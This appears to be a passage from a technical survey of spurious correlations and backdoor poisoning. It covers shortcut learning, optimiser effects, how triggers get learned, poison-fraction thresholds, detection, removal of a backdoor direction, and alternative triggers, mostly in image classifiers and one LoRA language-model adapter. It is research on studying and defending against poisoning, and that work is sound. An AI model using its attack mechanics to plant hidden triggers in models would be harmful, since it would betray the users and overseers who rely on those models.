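η·w₃·(1 − λ − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

For large γ this is close to η·w₃·(e^(−γ) − λ), so w₃ keeps growing only while e^(−γ) is above λ. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore assume that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority after about log(d)/η steps. An earlier analysis by Margalit Glasgow showed that this many steps are enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

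The proof bounds four parts of each neuron's weight vector at every step: the XOR direction that helps the neuron, the opposing XOR direction, w₃, and everything else. Early on, the outputs are close to zero, so a straight line approximates the loss well. That approximation fails later, so the proof then relies on the outputs for the two groups being nearly equal and opposite.

The same phases appeared in a simulation with d = 100, ten neurons and λ = 0.1. With weaker correlations, w₃ rose, overshot and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500. The network split into neurons that used XOR and neurons that used x₃, and it never fully lost the shortcut. With a large enough λ, it still eventually classified both groups perfectly.

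So the theorem leaves open whether the network would learn XOR with more training. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron with a fixed minority fraction λ, for which a rare minority delays learning XOR but doesn't prevent it. The neuron's shortcut weight settles at √γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), and its XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001 and the learning rate η is 0.05, it overtakes the shortcut weight after about 370 steps when the minority is 10% of the data, 1,700 steps when it is 1%, and 11,400 steps when it is 0.1%.

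With a finite training set, the delay in learning the core feature could become permanent. The network trains on the same minority examples repeatedly, and it may fit them using their noise before it learns that feature, as it does with single-view pictures. The theorem doesn't cover this possibility, and it also assumes binary inputs, two layers and a single shortcut.

### Is the core feature missing or only underweighted?

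A network that relies on a shortcut may still encode the core feature in its inner layers. To test this, researchers can freeze every layer except the last and retrain the last layer on data in which the groups are balanced. If accuracy on the worst group recovers, the network had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this method, called Deep Feature Reweighting, in "Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" (2022).

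The table gives worst-group accuracies that Fazla and Hashemi report for four image datasets. Their method, in the last column, first trains a deliberately biased network by giving extra weight to the images that this network already fits best. It then selects a tenth of the data, taking images that the biased network fits badly and filling any remaining places from the others. Finally, it trains a whole network on that tenth.

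| | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Whole network, balanced groups | Whole network, selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, retraining one layer works as well as anything else, so the problem seems to be almost entirely one of weighting. On the other datasets, the selected tenth does better by 4 to 9 points, which suggests that the frozen layers lacked something. (The retraining figures for the first two datasets come from other papers, so those comparisons are looser.)

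Waterbirds may also be an easy case. Networks for this dataset often start from weights trained on ImageNet, as in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments. Such a network has useful features for recognising birds before it is trained on Waterbirds, so the success of retraining is weak evidence of which features it would learn from spuriously correlated data alone.

Vasudeva and colleagues ran a harder test on networks that start from random weights. In their Dominoes dataset, the top half of each picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half is a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always determines the label, and the digit agrees with it in 95% or 99% of the training pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the network as trained, for the same network with the digit blacked out, and after retraining the last layer. Guessing would give 50%. Half the rows use the optimiser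 Adam, which the next section covers.

| Network and agreement | Optimiser | As trained | Digit blacked out | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, 95% | Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | SGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | Adam | 0.2% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | Adam | 9.6% | 18.3% | 82.7% |
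| ResNet-34, 99% | SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | Adam | 0.1% | 3.3% | 69.1% |

The first row shows misweighting. The network gets almost every picture in its worst group wrong, yet its inner layers contain enough information about the photograph for a retrained last layer to reach 71% accuracy. For ResNet-34 with SGD and 99% agreement, retraining does no better than guessing, so there was apparently little useful information to reweight. Even a score above 50% doesn't prove that training produced the feature, because a retrained last layer can extract some information from random features too.

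The failure can lie in the features a network learns or in the weights its last layer gives them, and the rarity of the minority group seems to be an important factor. This fits the XOR analysis. When the spurious correlation is moderate, some neurons specialise in the true rule, and retraining the last layer can give them more weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that Deep Feature Reweighting works this way. In the extreme case their theorem covers, no neuron has learned XOR to a useful degree.

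A network that has learned the core feature but gives too much weight to the spurious one can be corrected with a small balanced dataset, though someone has to know what the spurious feature is to balance the data. If the network never learned the core feature, training itself has to change.

### Adam and SGD

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. In the simplest version, only the sign of the gradient remains, so every weight moves by the same amount in each step. Suppose each feature corresponds to a single weight, and the gradient is 1 for a strong feature and 0.05 for a weak one. Gradient descent moves the strong feature's weight twenty times as far as the weak one's, while the sign version moves both equally far.

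Vasudeva and colleagues prove a result of this kind for points in a plane. One class forms a single cloud on the left, and the other forms two clouds, at the upper right and lower right. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. The upper and lower clouds push a neuron's vertical weight in opposite directions, and the two pushes nearly cancel. Under gradient descent, every neuron's weight vector ends up horizontal and the boundary is a straight line. The sign version of gradient descent magnifies the small remaining push, so some weight vectors turn diagonal and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. In simulations, the bent boundary improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

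The difference between SGD and Adam can be much larger when the spurious correlation changes at test time. Vasudeva and colleagues marked handwritten zeros with a red patch, and ones and twos with a green patch, then swapped the colours in the test set. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, and one trained with Adam 86%. In the Dominoes experiment, accuracy after last-layer retraining was 11 to 23 points higher with Adam than with SGD, so the choice of optimiser evidently affected the network's representation as well as how the last layer weighted its features.

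Results on standard benchmarks are more mixed. CelebA consists of photographs of faces, MultiNLI of pairs of sentences, and CivilComments of online comments.

| | SGD, average | Adam, average | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 93.7% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 80.2% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 73.0% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

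The gains in worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets are within the variation between runs. The gain on CivilComments is large, but average accuracy also rose by 11 points, so SGD may have trained that model badly. MultiNLI is the most convincing case, because worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points while the average barely changed.

Vasudeva and colleagues looked more closely at what the networks encode, using artificial binary data in which the true rule depends on eight entries and a single spurious entry agrees with it 90% of the time. They retrained the last layer to predict either the rule or the spurious entry, and measured how well its predictions correlated with the correct answer. With SGD, the correlations were 0.51 for the rule and 0.78 for the spurious entry, compared with 0.87 and 0.36 with Adam. The networks learned the spurious entry early with both optimisers, but those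 trained with Adam later lost much of it. Vasudeva and colleagues don't recommend Adam in every case, because a preference for simple features often helps on new data that resemble the training data.

### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate across several architectures and datasets. Most of the artificial datasets had minority shares of 2.5% or 10%. Accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation generally rose with the learning rate, until training became unstable. A high learning rate did about as well as, or better than, changes to other settings, including batch size, momentum and penalties on large weights. The main plots rescale each curve, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

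The proposed explanation is that early in training, when the network relies on the spurious feature, large steps quickly increase its weights and therefore its outputs, making it confidently wrong about the minority. In a batch of 1,000 pictures, 25 might be in the minority. If the outputs have size 1, each minority picture has a gradient weight of 0.73 and each majority picture 0.27, so the minority supplies about 6% of the total. If the outputs have size 5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the minority supplies 79%. The next steps then push strongly against reliance on the spurious feature.

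Barsbey and colleagues argue that this pressure is missing when the learning rate is small, so the network can keep the spurious feature while memorising the minority. In their experiments, the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority pictures during training correlated strongly with final accuracy on unbiased data. This supports their explanation, although the two could rise together for another reason. The XOR theorem suggests that the mechanism fails if the minority is rare enough, because even confident errors on it are then too few to make the network drop the spurious feature.

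This mechanism favours the core feature because that feature also fits the minority examples, whereas benign oscillation can help any weak feature. If the core feature were less reliable than the spurious one in the training data, as in the example with environments, the same pressure would presumably work against it.

Barsbey and colleagues found signs of the effect in ordinary image classification too. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with high learning rates relied more on the outlines of objects, and less on backgrounds, colours and textures, than networks trained with low rates. Some of the known benefit of high learning rates may therefore come from weakening spurious features that nobody has labelled.

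### Training away from what the network has learned

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) takes a more direct approach, which is to stop a network from learning the same features again. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions of different strength, known as singular vectors, and a few of these grow much faster than the rest during training. When Yunis removed the weaker half from every matrix but the last, the networks performed almost as well as before, so the strong directions carry most of what a network has learned.

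This suggests training networks in rounds and projecting the gradient away from directions that earlier rounds used. If the first network learns to recognise wolves by the snow, a later one has to use something else. The procedure doesn't distinguish spurious features from other features, so nobody has to identify the spurious one beforehand, but it would also steer later networks away from the wolf itself if the first had learned that. Someone still has to choose between the resulting networks, or combine them, using data from the conditions in which they will be used.

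Yunis reports that the method overcomes spurious correlations in simple settings. In one test, the middle layers of networks from early rounds encoded much less information about CIFAR photographs than those of networks from later rounds. This is further evidence that ordinary training can fail to learn a feature at all. Reweighting the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers never extracted.

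The approach has been less successful on practical tasks. On data that differed from the training set, ensembles built with projected gradients did no better than ensembles of networks that differed only in their random initialisation. A second method, which penalises networks for treating the same pairs of examples as similar, did better than these randomly initialised ensembles on images. For language models, neither this penalty nor several other ways of encouraging diversity clearly improved results.

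## Is a backdoor trigger a feature or a memorised exception?

An attacker plants a backdoor trigger on purpose, unlike the snow that happens to appear in photographs of wolves. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoored model as one that gives the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is added to an image, but does about as well on images without the trigger as if nobody had tampered with its training data. In one experiment, a network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images (a training set in which some images carry the trigger) classified 86.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 10.7% of the same images with the trigger added. About a tenth of the images belong to the chosen class, so roughly 10% would still be classified correctly even if the trigger always worked.

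Suppose a poisoned training image shows a horse with a small yellow square and is labelled "aeroplane". A network could learn the square as a feature that indicates aeroplanes. It could also treat the image as an exception and memorise it through its noise, as it does with other mislabelled images, but this would not create a backdoor, because a new image of a horse with a yellow square doesn't contain the same noise. For the backdoor to work, the network must respond to the square itself. It is still unclear whether networks learn the square in the same way as any other feature, or as a separate rule that a model can adopt only because it has spare capacity.

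### Why a trigger can look like a natural feature

Many defences look for poisoned images as outliers in the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this cannot work in general:

1. To recognise outliers, one has to know what normal data look like. Classical statistics assumes a known shape, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.
2. An attacker can use a pattern that already occurs in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images tended to see a cat in other images once a hat was added.
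3. Some triggers need no attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.
4. So without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish triggers from features.

The argument is strongest for the hats. If one person pastes hats onto cats and another collects photographs of cats in hats, the two datasets could be identical, and any detector would have to return the same result for both. The argument is less troubling for the horse labelled "aeroplane", because anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. The conclusion still holds, because recognising a horse relies on knowledge about the data, but people often have such knowledge.

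Some existing defences assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's inner layers. Others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it. A defence could instead make the model ignore any pattern that appears in fewer images than an attacker could plausibly alter, but this would also discard rare features that the network needs, such as the otterhound's coat.

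The argument is about what someone can infer from the training data, so it doesn't show that a network processes a trigger and a natural feature in the same way.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Its support is the set of training images that have the property. To define strength, they use the margin, which is the network's score for an image's recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the network has trained on exactly k other images that have it. The strength at k is the gain from one more such image:

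s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes very little. The network never trains on the image used to measure its margin, so memorising the noise of individual images should barely affect g. Strength therefore measures how well the pattern carries over to new images.

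A successful trigger has to be strong at some value of k. The margin g for the attacker's label is low without poisoned images and high with all of them, so it must rise in between. If it rises from −5 to 5 over 500 images, the average strength is 0.02 per image.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10. In each setting they trained 100,000 small networks, in most cases on random halves of the training set. For every image they then fitted a formula that predicts its margin from the list of images a network had trained on:

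margin ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ·(1 if the network trained on image i, otherwise 0)

The trigger's strength is roughly the average weight of the poisoned images minus the average weight of the clean ones. It is a difference because the subsets have a fixed size, so including one more poisoned image means leaving out a clean one.

They computed this difference for each training image and checked whether poisoned images scored higher than clean ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. In the table, the poison fraction is the share of all training images that are poisoned. Accuracy is measured on test images with the trigger, against their true labels.

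| Labels of poisoned images | Poison fraction | Accuracy with trigger | AUROC of strength | AUROC of practical detector | Accuracy with trigger after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 1.5% | 19.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 85.1% |
| Changed | 5% | 12.9% | 60.9% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Changed | 1.5% | 49.6% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| Changed | 5% | 10.7% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| Unchanged | 1.5% | 75.6% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 83.7% |
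| Unchanged | 5% | 41.9% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Unchanged | 5% | 71.7% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 84.0% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 52.1% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 84.7% |

In seven settings the AUROC was at least 97%, even where the backdoor was fairly weak. The exception, at 60.9%, was one of the most effective backdoors. Its training set had 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half nearly always contained between 1,180 and 1,320 of them. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger, so one more poisoned image made no difference. The curve g was flat across that range, and the measured strength was therefore close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random subsets of 30%, which contained about 750 poisoned images, g was still rising and the AUROC was 99.34%.

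This failure follows from the definition, which tests the slope of g at only one point, whereas the argument that g must rise shows only that it is steep somewhere. The networks in the multi-view theorem behave similarly, because once they have learned a feature, further examples of it add almost nothing to the gradient. In the other setting with changed labels and 5% poisoned images, g did not level off, so the number of images at which it does also depends on the attack.

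These AUROC values test the assumption rather than a usable detector, because computing them requires knowing which images are poisoned. A defender, who doesn't know this, has to search for a group of images that strongly reinforce each other's margins. Khaddaj and colleagues designed a search that achieved AUROCs of 74–96%, using the smaller subsets for the difficult setting. They then removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training set (a fifth in that setting) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images recovered to 83–85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

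With a poison fraction of 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images removed were clean. These could include images with a strong natural feature, such as those of a rare breed. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger. That is reasonable if the goal is a model without any triggers, but less so if the model must also recognise the breed. An earlier defence that makes a different assumption, that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones, did as well or nearly as well in seven of the eight settings.

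### Spare capacity

A different explanation starts from what a model can represent. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) consider a learner that chooses from a fixed class of classifiers and returns any one that makes no errors on its training data. They assume that the class contains a classifier h* that is always right, and that the trigger doesn't change the true label. For instance, a spam email with an odd character added is still spam.

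The memorisation capacity they define for the class counts how many arbitrary rules a model can add without changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs. Formally, it is the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, whichever label each set is given, the class contains a classifier that gives those labels on the sets and still agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

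This can happen in a linear classifier. If the corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every ordinary picture, the weight on that pixel has no effect on ordinary pictures' scores. If those scores all lie between −5 and 5, a weight of 10 on the corner pixel gives every picture with a white corner a positive score. More generally, if pictures have d pixels but ordinary ones vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s.

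Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the model class has a capacity of at least one for the sets of inputs that the available triggers produce, and impossible if that capacity is zero. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The capacity is zero, for example, when the data points fill a disc, the models are straight lines through its centre, and one of those lines separates the two labels. Any other line through the centre misclassifies some ordinary points, so the model cannot learn an extra rule as well.

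But this example also shows how strict the definition is. If the points are spread evenly, turning the line by one degree misclassifies only 0.56% of them, which an attacker might gladly accept. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a case where such compromises matter. Their two classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds, and the attacker shifts and relabels a share π of one class. Since the clouds extend everywhere, a linear classifier cannot change without affecting some ordinary points. Yet its clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is tiny when π is small. With clouds that allow 97.7% clean accuracy, the attack success rate can approach 99.4% if the trigger is strong enough. A strong trigger moves points to places where ordinary data almost never occur, so nearly free capacity is enough. (Manoj and Blum's theorems don't formally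 cover this case, because no classifier is always right on overlapping clouds.)

### Where the two explanations differ

The feature view and the capacity view are less opposed than the word "memorisation" suggests. Manoj and Blum don't use it to mean that the model stores individual training examples. In the corner-pixel example, the model learns one weight from many poisoned pictures and applies it to new ones, so the white corner is a feature in the sense of the two-patch model. Spare capacity lets that weight grow without spoiling anything else. The feature view is mainly about what the model picks up in training, and the capacity view about what it has room for.

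The two views differ more clearly in what they can explain. On the feature view, a pattern that recurs with a consistent label should be a good candidate for a feature. That view alone doesn't predict the zero-capacity example, in which a model can't learn any trigger without losing accuracy on clean data. Manoj and Blum's theory assumes that an attacker adds mislabelled examples, so it doesn't cover the tennis ball, which works without any poisoned examples, or the hats, which work with correct labels.

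For large networks, the capacity view has the same weakness as the capacity bounds on generalisation. A network that can fit random labels has room for almost any trigger, so its capacity can't explain why some triggers work better than others. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, the same network classified 20% of triggered images correctly in one setting and 76% in another, with a poison fraction of 1.5% in both.

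Manoj and Blum's guarantee also requires an unrealistic number of poisoned examples for such networks. The number grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a network that can fit 50,000 random labels, this dimension is presumably in the tens of thousands. The guarantee would then require more poisoned images than CIFAR-10 could reasonably contain, but in practice 750 were enough. The competition between γ and the noise coefficients explains why gradient descent prefers the one shared pattern to thousands of separate exceptions, which the guarantee does not account for.

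Limiting a model's flexibility can help it resist backdoors. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that how well a model learns a backdoor depends on the model's complexity, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned examples. With some training settings, models were highly accurate on clean data and also resisted the backdoor. We would expect this if backdoors need spare capacity. But the same settings may also slow the learning of any feature with few examples, so the result doesn't show whether a trigger is a feature or a memorised exception.

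Manoj and Blum also conclude that training loss can help detect a backdoor if the learner knows which patterns an attacker might add. Suppose the learner looks for a classifier that stays correct when any of these patterns is added to an image. The classifier must then still label an ordinary horse "horse" when a yellow square is added, but the poisoned horse with the same square has the label "aeroplane". No classifier can satisfy both demands, so a high training loss is a warning that the data contain a backdoor. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, a method for learning a classifier without a backdoor can be turned into a method for filtering out the poisoned examples, and vice versa. Both methods rely on knowing the possible triggers, the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues consider unavoidable.

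### How early networks learn triggers

If networks memorised poisoned images with wrong labels as exceptions, they should fit them late, as they usually do with other mislabelled images.

Networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compares the training loss on poisoned and clean images for nine attacks. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) finds the same in most cases, and the loss falls faster when there are more poisoned images or the trigger is stronger. The exceptions involve BadNets, an attack that typically adds a small patch to the image, where the loss on poisoned images was sometimes no lower than on clean ones.

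This pattern favours the feature view. A trigger that looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label is much easier to learn than the many shapes of a horse. Manoj and Blum's theory doesn't model the training process, so it makes no prediction about timing.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* uses early learning to detect poisoned images. It isolates images whose loss falls unusually early and later trains the model to unlearn them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several successors that separate poisoned from clean images more carefully. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* can miss poisoned images whose loss stays high, even though the average loss of poisoned images falls early. It can also flag clean images, since networks fit images with an easy spurious feature early as well. For example, it might flag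 a land bird in front of a forest along with a horse with a yellow square.

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. Its attack success rate reached 100%, while its clean accuracy was only 73%. After another 100 epochs of training on clean images alone, its clean accuracy had risen to 91%, and its attack success rate was still 100%.

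They explain this with the first-order expansion that describes the lazy regime, taken around the network's weights just after it learns the backdoor. In this approximation, if later training moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient for triggered images, the output on those images stays the same and the backdoor survives. The measured angles were 71° to 79°, whereas two random directions in a network with millions of weights would be much closer to 90°. The condition therefore holds only roughly, and the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

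There may be a simpler reason. In the two-patch model, training changes the weights only by multiples of training patches, so if no patch contains the trigger, hardly anything reduces the network's response to it. The two views agree here, because a direction that clean images don't use is what Manoj and Blum mean by spare capacity. More training on clean data may therefore do little to remove a backdoor.

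### Directions inside the network

Another way to remove a backdoor is to find where the network represents the trigger. Seddik and Seddik show in a small model how such a representation can form. They study a single neuron with the output

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)·(u·x)² + c

in which u is a trainable feature direction. If u is perpendicular to the trigger, the best value of β is zero, so the poisoned data give the neuron no reason to use its squared term. Their exact results simply assume that u points along the trigger (after adjusting for the shape of the noise). But when they trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the overlap between u and the trigger was 60% to 95% of its highest possible value. The linear classifier in the same study also acquires a backdoor, so a trigger doesn't need feature learning, although it has to be stronger without it.

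Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a similar direction in full-sized networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through a series of layers. Karayalçin and colleagues fed each network pairs of images, with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in the activations of one layer. They then tested whether this direction r controls the backdoor. Adding it to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class. To remove it, they changed the weight matrices that write to the network's main stream of activations:

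W ← W − r·rᵀ·W

where r has length 1. After this change, the layers can no longer write anything along r.

| Dataset | Networks | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
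| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Only the attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image survived, and only on CIFAR-100. If the networks had memorised the poisoned images one by one, removing a single direction should not have had such a large effect. The result is still consistent with the capacity view, because an extra rule for all triggered images could also use a single direction.

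On CIFAR-10, the direction r must represent something more specific than the attacker's class. If removing r stopped the network from ever predicting that class, clean accuracy would fall by about 9.5 points, but it fell by only 1.5. The other two datasets give weaker evidence because they have 100 and 200 classes. Losing one class completely would lower accuracy there by only about 0.8 and 0.35 points, not much more than the observed drops of 0.6 and 0.3. Measuring accuracy on the attacker's class alone would settle the question.

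Finding r requires knowing the trigger, so this is a research tool and not yet a defence. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, by checking whether one class's output weights line up unusually well with the early layers. This worked for two subtle attacks, one of which slightly warps the image, but failed for visible patch triggers. Information about subtle triggers also reaches the prediction-making part of the network at an earlier layer than information about fixed patterns does, so a detector for one kind may miss the other.

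### Alternative triggers

If a backdoor is a direction inside the network, patterns other than the original trigger might also activate it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that such alternative triggers are inevitable. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. The trigger shifts an image's internal representation, on average, along a direction r.
2. The last layer turns a shift along r into a higher score for the attacker's class.
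3. The network compresses images into far fewer numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and its representation just before the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512.
4. So many different changes to the pixels should produce a similar shift along r and activate the backdoor.

This is closer to a plausibility argument than a proof, although Abad and colleagues call it a theoretical proof. The first two steps rest on assumptions and measurements, and compression alone doesn't guarantee that a small change to the pixels can produce the required shift.

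They therefore searched for alternative triggers before and after applying defences, adjusting each image slightly so that its representation moved along r and the network chose the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, two defences that repair a trained network reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that small, carefully chosen changes can mislead ordinary networks too, so Abad and colleagues' results would be more convincing if they also reported the same search on networks that never had a backdoor. They tested only the original trigger on such networks, and it did no better than chance. Some of the successes after a defence may therefore reflect a general weakness of image classifiers rather than a backdoor that survived. A search without any guidance from r often worked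 about as well, which fits both explanations. The changes also differ for every image, so they are not triggers in the sense of a single pattern that works on all images.

Karayalçin and colleagues altered clean images to make the network misclassify them as any other class, then examined those it assigned to the attacker's class. For two subtle attacks, the alterations had moved the representation towards the backdoor direction in the middle layers. For a visible patch, the similarity to that direction appeared only in the final layers, where it probably just reflected the predicted class. Changes that cause errors therefore sometimes work through the backdoor, but apparently not for every kind of trigger.

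*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a narrower result in a language model, with the backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model. The trigger was a citation of a particular section of an internet standard. The researchers expected that citing any technical authority with a section number would also work, because a general pattern seemed easier for the model to store than one exact phrase. They tested 42 related phrases and found that the backdoor generalised less broadly than expected. Natural variations of a trigger may therefore fail even where a computer search would find alternatives that work.

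If a backdoor can have alternative triggers, it is easier to detect, because a defender can find it through any pattern that activates it, but its removal is harder to verify. A low success rate for the original trigger doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since other triggers may still work. Finding such triggers suggests that the backdoor remains only if the search succeeds more often on the repaired network than on a comparable network that never had a backdoor.

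## What determines whether a trigger is learned

A backdoor works only if the network learns the trigger before it memorises the poisoned images individually. The number of poisoned images needed depends on how strong the trigger is and how much the rest of the data vary in the same direction.

### The trigger against the noise

The update rule for the two-patch model gives a first estimate. Suppose p pictures of class −1 carry the same trigger v in an extra patch and have the label +1. The escape times of the trigger and of each picture's noise ξᵢ then compare in the same way as for a shared feature, with p as the number of pictures that contain the pattern:

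T(noise) / T(trigger) = p · (|v| / σ√d)^q

When this ratio is well above 1, the network learns the trigger first. With q = 3 and a trigger half as long as the noise, 20 poisoned pictures give a ratio of 2.5, so the network learns the trigger first. A single poisoned picture gives 0.125, so the network memorises that picture instead. The ratio reaches 1 at eight pictures, and halving the trigger's length would raise that number to 64. This illustration is drawn from the update rule, not a published theorem, and a proof would probably need a much wider margin.

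The number of clean pictures does not appear in the formula. Gradient descent averages over the whole training set, so adding clean pictures weakens each poisoned picture's pull along v and along ξᵢ equally.

For the attack to work, the network must learn the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the true feature, which a triggered picture also contains. Suppose the true feature moves the output by 3 towards the correct class. If the trigger moves it by 5 towards the attacker's class, a new picture with the trigger gets an output of 2 for the attacker's class. If the trigger moves it by only 2 and each poisoned training picture's own noise adds another 3, those training pictures also get an output of 2 for the attacker's class. But a new picture with the trigger doesn't contain that noise, so its output is 1 for the correct class and the attack fails.

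With the ordinary ReLU (q = 1), the responses to the trigger and the noise grow together. The response to the trigger is then about p·(|v|/σ√d)² times the response to a picture's own noise. This ratio is 5 for the 20 pictures in the example and 1 for four pictures. We should therefore expect the backdoor to strengthen gradually as the attacker adds pictures, without a sharp threshold.

### The trigger against the true features

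Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a theorem about a similar network, but their condition compares the trigger with the true features instead of the noise. Each of their n training pictures contains one of K perpendicular features, all equally common and of length 1, and the trigger replaces one of the noise patches in p of them. The activation function cubes small inputs. In the limit of very high dimension, the network reaches almost perfect clean accuracy and an almost perfect attack success rate if

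p·|v|² is far above n/K

Here n/K is the number of pictures that contain any one feature. With ten features and a trigger of length 5, p has to be far above 40 for 10,000 pictures and far above 400 for 100,000. This condition therefore requires a minimum fraction of the whole training set to be poisoned, whereas the race against the noise requires a minimum number of poisoned pictures.

Under this condition, the network learns the trigger before the true features. It also learns the trigger before the noise, because the theorem's other assumptions ensure that it learns the features before the noise.

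The proof also has to show that the features don't overtake the trigger later. If they did, the network would stop predicting the wrong labels given to the poisoned pictures, so these pictures would get large gradient weights. Fitting their wrong labels would push the response to the true feature down and the response to the trigger up. The same correction might help a trigger that starts behind, so the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

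Li and Liu's experiments suggest that it isn't. They trained networks on handwritten digits with a small patch as the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if its success rate was above 95%. The table gives the lowest poison fraction they tested that succeeded (they tested 1% to 10% in steps of one percentage point). The numbers of images are calculated from the fractions.

| Training images | Lowest successful poison fraction | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
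|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None up to 10% | More than 200 | 69.0% at 10% |
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 96.3% |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 | 95.5% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 99.3% |

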